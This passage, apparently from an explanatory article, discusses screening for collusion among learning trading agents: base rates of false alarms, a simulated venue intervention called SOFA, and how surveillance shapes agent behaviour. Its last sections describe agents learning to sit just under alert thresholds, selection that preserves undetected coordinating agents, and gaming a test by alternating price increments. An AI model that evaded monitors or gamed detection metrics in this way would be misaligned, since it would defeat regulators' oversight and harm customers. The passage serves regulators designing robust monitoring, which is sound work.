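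A change over time looks more promising. If B copied A 60% of the time in January and 90% in June, it may have learned to copy A more often. But a fixed rule to copy A only in volatile markets would produce the same figures if June was more volatile, and so would an engineer's hand-written update to the program. Comparing the two months at similar levels of volatility tests for the fixed rule, and the firm's release records would help show whether an engineer changed the program. An investigator would still have to show that A's trades caused the change.

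If A's systems fail for an hour for reasons unrelated to the market, and B widens its spread only during that hour, shared news is an unlikely explanation for the change. Such an outage resembles a forced deviation, except that nobody had to arrange it. These outages are rare, though, and an hour of data shows only how B reacts now, not how it came to react that way.

These measures may fail to detect successful coordination. If A and B both quote 3 cents every minute because each would match a cut, each firm's past quotes perfectly predict its next one. Transfer entropy is then zero in both directions, as it would be if the firms did not react to each other. The measures are most useful while agents are still learning to coordinate, or after a disturbance.

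### Ten guilty pairs among a thousand

Supervisors would have to apply any such measure to many firms, most of them innocent. Suppose a market has 1,000 pairs of traders, of which 10 are coordinating, and a screen catches 90% of the coordinating pairs but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Coordinating | Not coordinating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
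| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged pairs are coordinating, even though the screen sounds accurate. Supervisors also can't tell from the number of alerts whether any pairs are coordinating. If none were, the screen would still flag 50 on average, and chance would often move the count up or down by seven, so a total of 59 would not be unusual.

A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same accuracy, it would again flag 8 of the 9 coordinating pairs but only 2 or 3 of the 50 others. But two tests based on the same quotes are likely to make the same mistakes, because two agents that react to the same news will look suspicious on both. The second test should draw on different evidence, such as the firms' training logs or a forced deviation on copies of their agents.

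Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. Searching for larger groups raises the number of false alarms because there are more groups to test. Fifty market makers form 1,225 pairs but 19,600 groups of three, and a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 980 of those groups of three if none were coordinating.

All this assumes somebody knows the screen's error rates. In the Nasdaq case, the convention collapsed in public and investigators later obtained evidence from the firms. Nobody has a comparable set of confirmed cases among learning agents, so error rates would have to come from simulations and might be quite different in a real market. A screen is therefore best used to choose which firms to examine more closely.

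### A venue that doesn't need to identify anyone

A trading venue may be able to reduce the harm from wide spreads without establishing who caused them. A simulation study by Wu and colleagues tests an intervention called SOFA (State-aligned Order-Flow Allocation). The simulated venue cannot see the market makers' goals, programs or learning. It can only announce how it will divide customers among them and then do so.

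Under SOFA, the venue first scores how hard it would be to justify a wide spread by risk, based on recent volatility and the size of the last price change. If the score is high enough and the venue has not intervened too often lately, it announces how strongly it will favour tight quotes. After the market makers have quoted, it sends extra customers to those with the tightest quotes. A market maker that undercuts nine rivals by three ticks (the smallest price steps) gets roughly half the customers during an intervention and a tenth of them otherwise.

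The venue intervened in about one round in five. In the comparison with random timing, Wu and colleagues kept the strengths exactly the same and changed only when the venue applied them. The table gives the average distance across the 20 groups of market makers, in ticks, between the price customers paid or received and the market's reference price:

| Market conditions | Random timing | SOFA | Change |
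|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6.347 | 6.307 | −0.040 |
| High risk | 6.309 | 6.440 | +0.131 |
| All | 6.342 | 6.351 | +0.009 |

The low-risk saving was less than 1% of the cost, and customers as a whole paid slightly more. SOFA made about 9% of its interventions in high-risk periods, compared with 19% under random timing, so market makers had less reason to quote tightly when risk was high. Customers as a whole paid slightly less in four of five other versions of the market, including one with 20 market makers.

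These agents also quoted close to the simulation's limit of 7 ticks from the reference price. Real customers would probably trade less at such prices, but the simulated ones always traded the same amount. The researchers built the risk score from the simulator's own labels for calm and risky periods, which a real venue would have to estimate.

SOFA does not detect collusion. When Wu and colleagues forced one market maker to undercut the rest, they found no sign that the others punished it afterwards. Spreads were still wide, and changing the reward for tight quotes still affected them. This makes SOFA useful to a venue that wants to act before anyone has established why spreads are wide.

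### Judging a rule after agents adapt

A test on agents that can't learn may greatly overstate a rule's effect. Suppose nine market makers quote 6 ticks from the reference price and a tenth quotes 3. If the venue divides customers equally among them, customers pay 5.7 ticks on average. If a new rule sends half of the customers to the tightest quote and divides the rest equally among the other nine market makers, the average falls to 4.5 ticks, even though no one has changed their quote.

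But the tenth market maker can win the extra customers by quoting only 1 tick better than the others. Once it learns this, it quotes 5 ticks, which raises the average cost to 5.5 and cuts the saving from 1.2 ticks to 0.2. If the other nine instead learn to compete for the extra customers, the final saving could be larger than the first test suggested. The venue can't tell which will happen without letting the agents adapt.

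Wu and colleagues have direct evidence that their agents learned to use the venue's announcements. When the market makers saw the previous round's announcement instead of the current one, low-risk costs rose by 0.034 ticks. The agents were also responding to the reward that followed the announcement, since costs rose by 0.224 ticks in another version where the venue gave each market maker the extra customers that someone else's quote had earned.

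### When monitoring becomes a training signal

A surveillance alert can affect agents in the same way. In the earlier example, the firm directly penalised an agent, which learned to quote just under the 4-cent alert threshold. Agents can also adapt without receiving any alerts, through the firm's choice of which versions to keep.

Suppose a firm trains 20 versions of an agent, and 10 of them hold spreads wide in coordination with a rival. The firm runs the screen from the earlier example, which catches 90% of coordinating agents, and discards every version it flags. About nine or ten competitive versions survive, along with one coordinating version that the screen missed. If the firm then picks the most profitable survivor, it may well pick the coordinating one. Later versions trained from it could inherit whatever made it hard to detect, and the screen would then catch far fewer coordinating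 agents, even if nobody at the firm intended this.

A Nasdaq dealer could easily pass a test for missing odd eighths without giving customers a better price. If it quotes $20⅛ to buy and $20⅜ to sell, it uses only odd eighths, but the spread is still 25 cents. Agents that had to pass this test could learn to alternate between odd and even eighths and charge as much as before.

Keeping a measure secret offers some protection, since a firm can't select agents to evade a measure it doesn't know about. But firms learn something about the measure every time a regulator questions them. A regulator could therefore track one measure, such as the average cost customers pay after allowing for risk, without ever using it to trigger an inquiry. If alerts fell by 80% while that cost stayed the same, the agents would probably have adapted to the alerts without competing any harder.

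An intervention, unlike a screen, may call for disclosure. SOFA worked better when market makers knew the current terms before they quoted, because the venue wanted them to respond to those terms. Regulators who use both screens and interventions would have reason to publish the order-routing terms and keep the details of their screens private.

Wu and colleagues' procedure for SOFA could also test a screen before anyone relies on it. Researchers would start two sets of runs from the same saved agents, one with the screen and one without. They would let the agents in both sets keep learning under the consequences a firm would attach to an alert, then count missed cases and false alarms again. The recount is needed because error rates measured before the agents adapted would apply only when the screen is first introduced.
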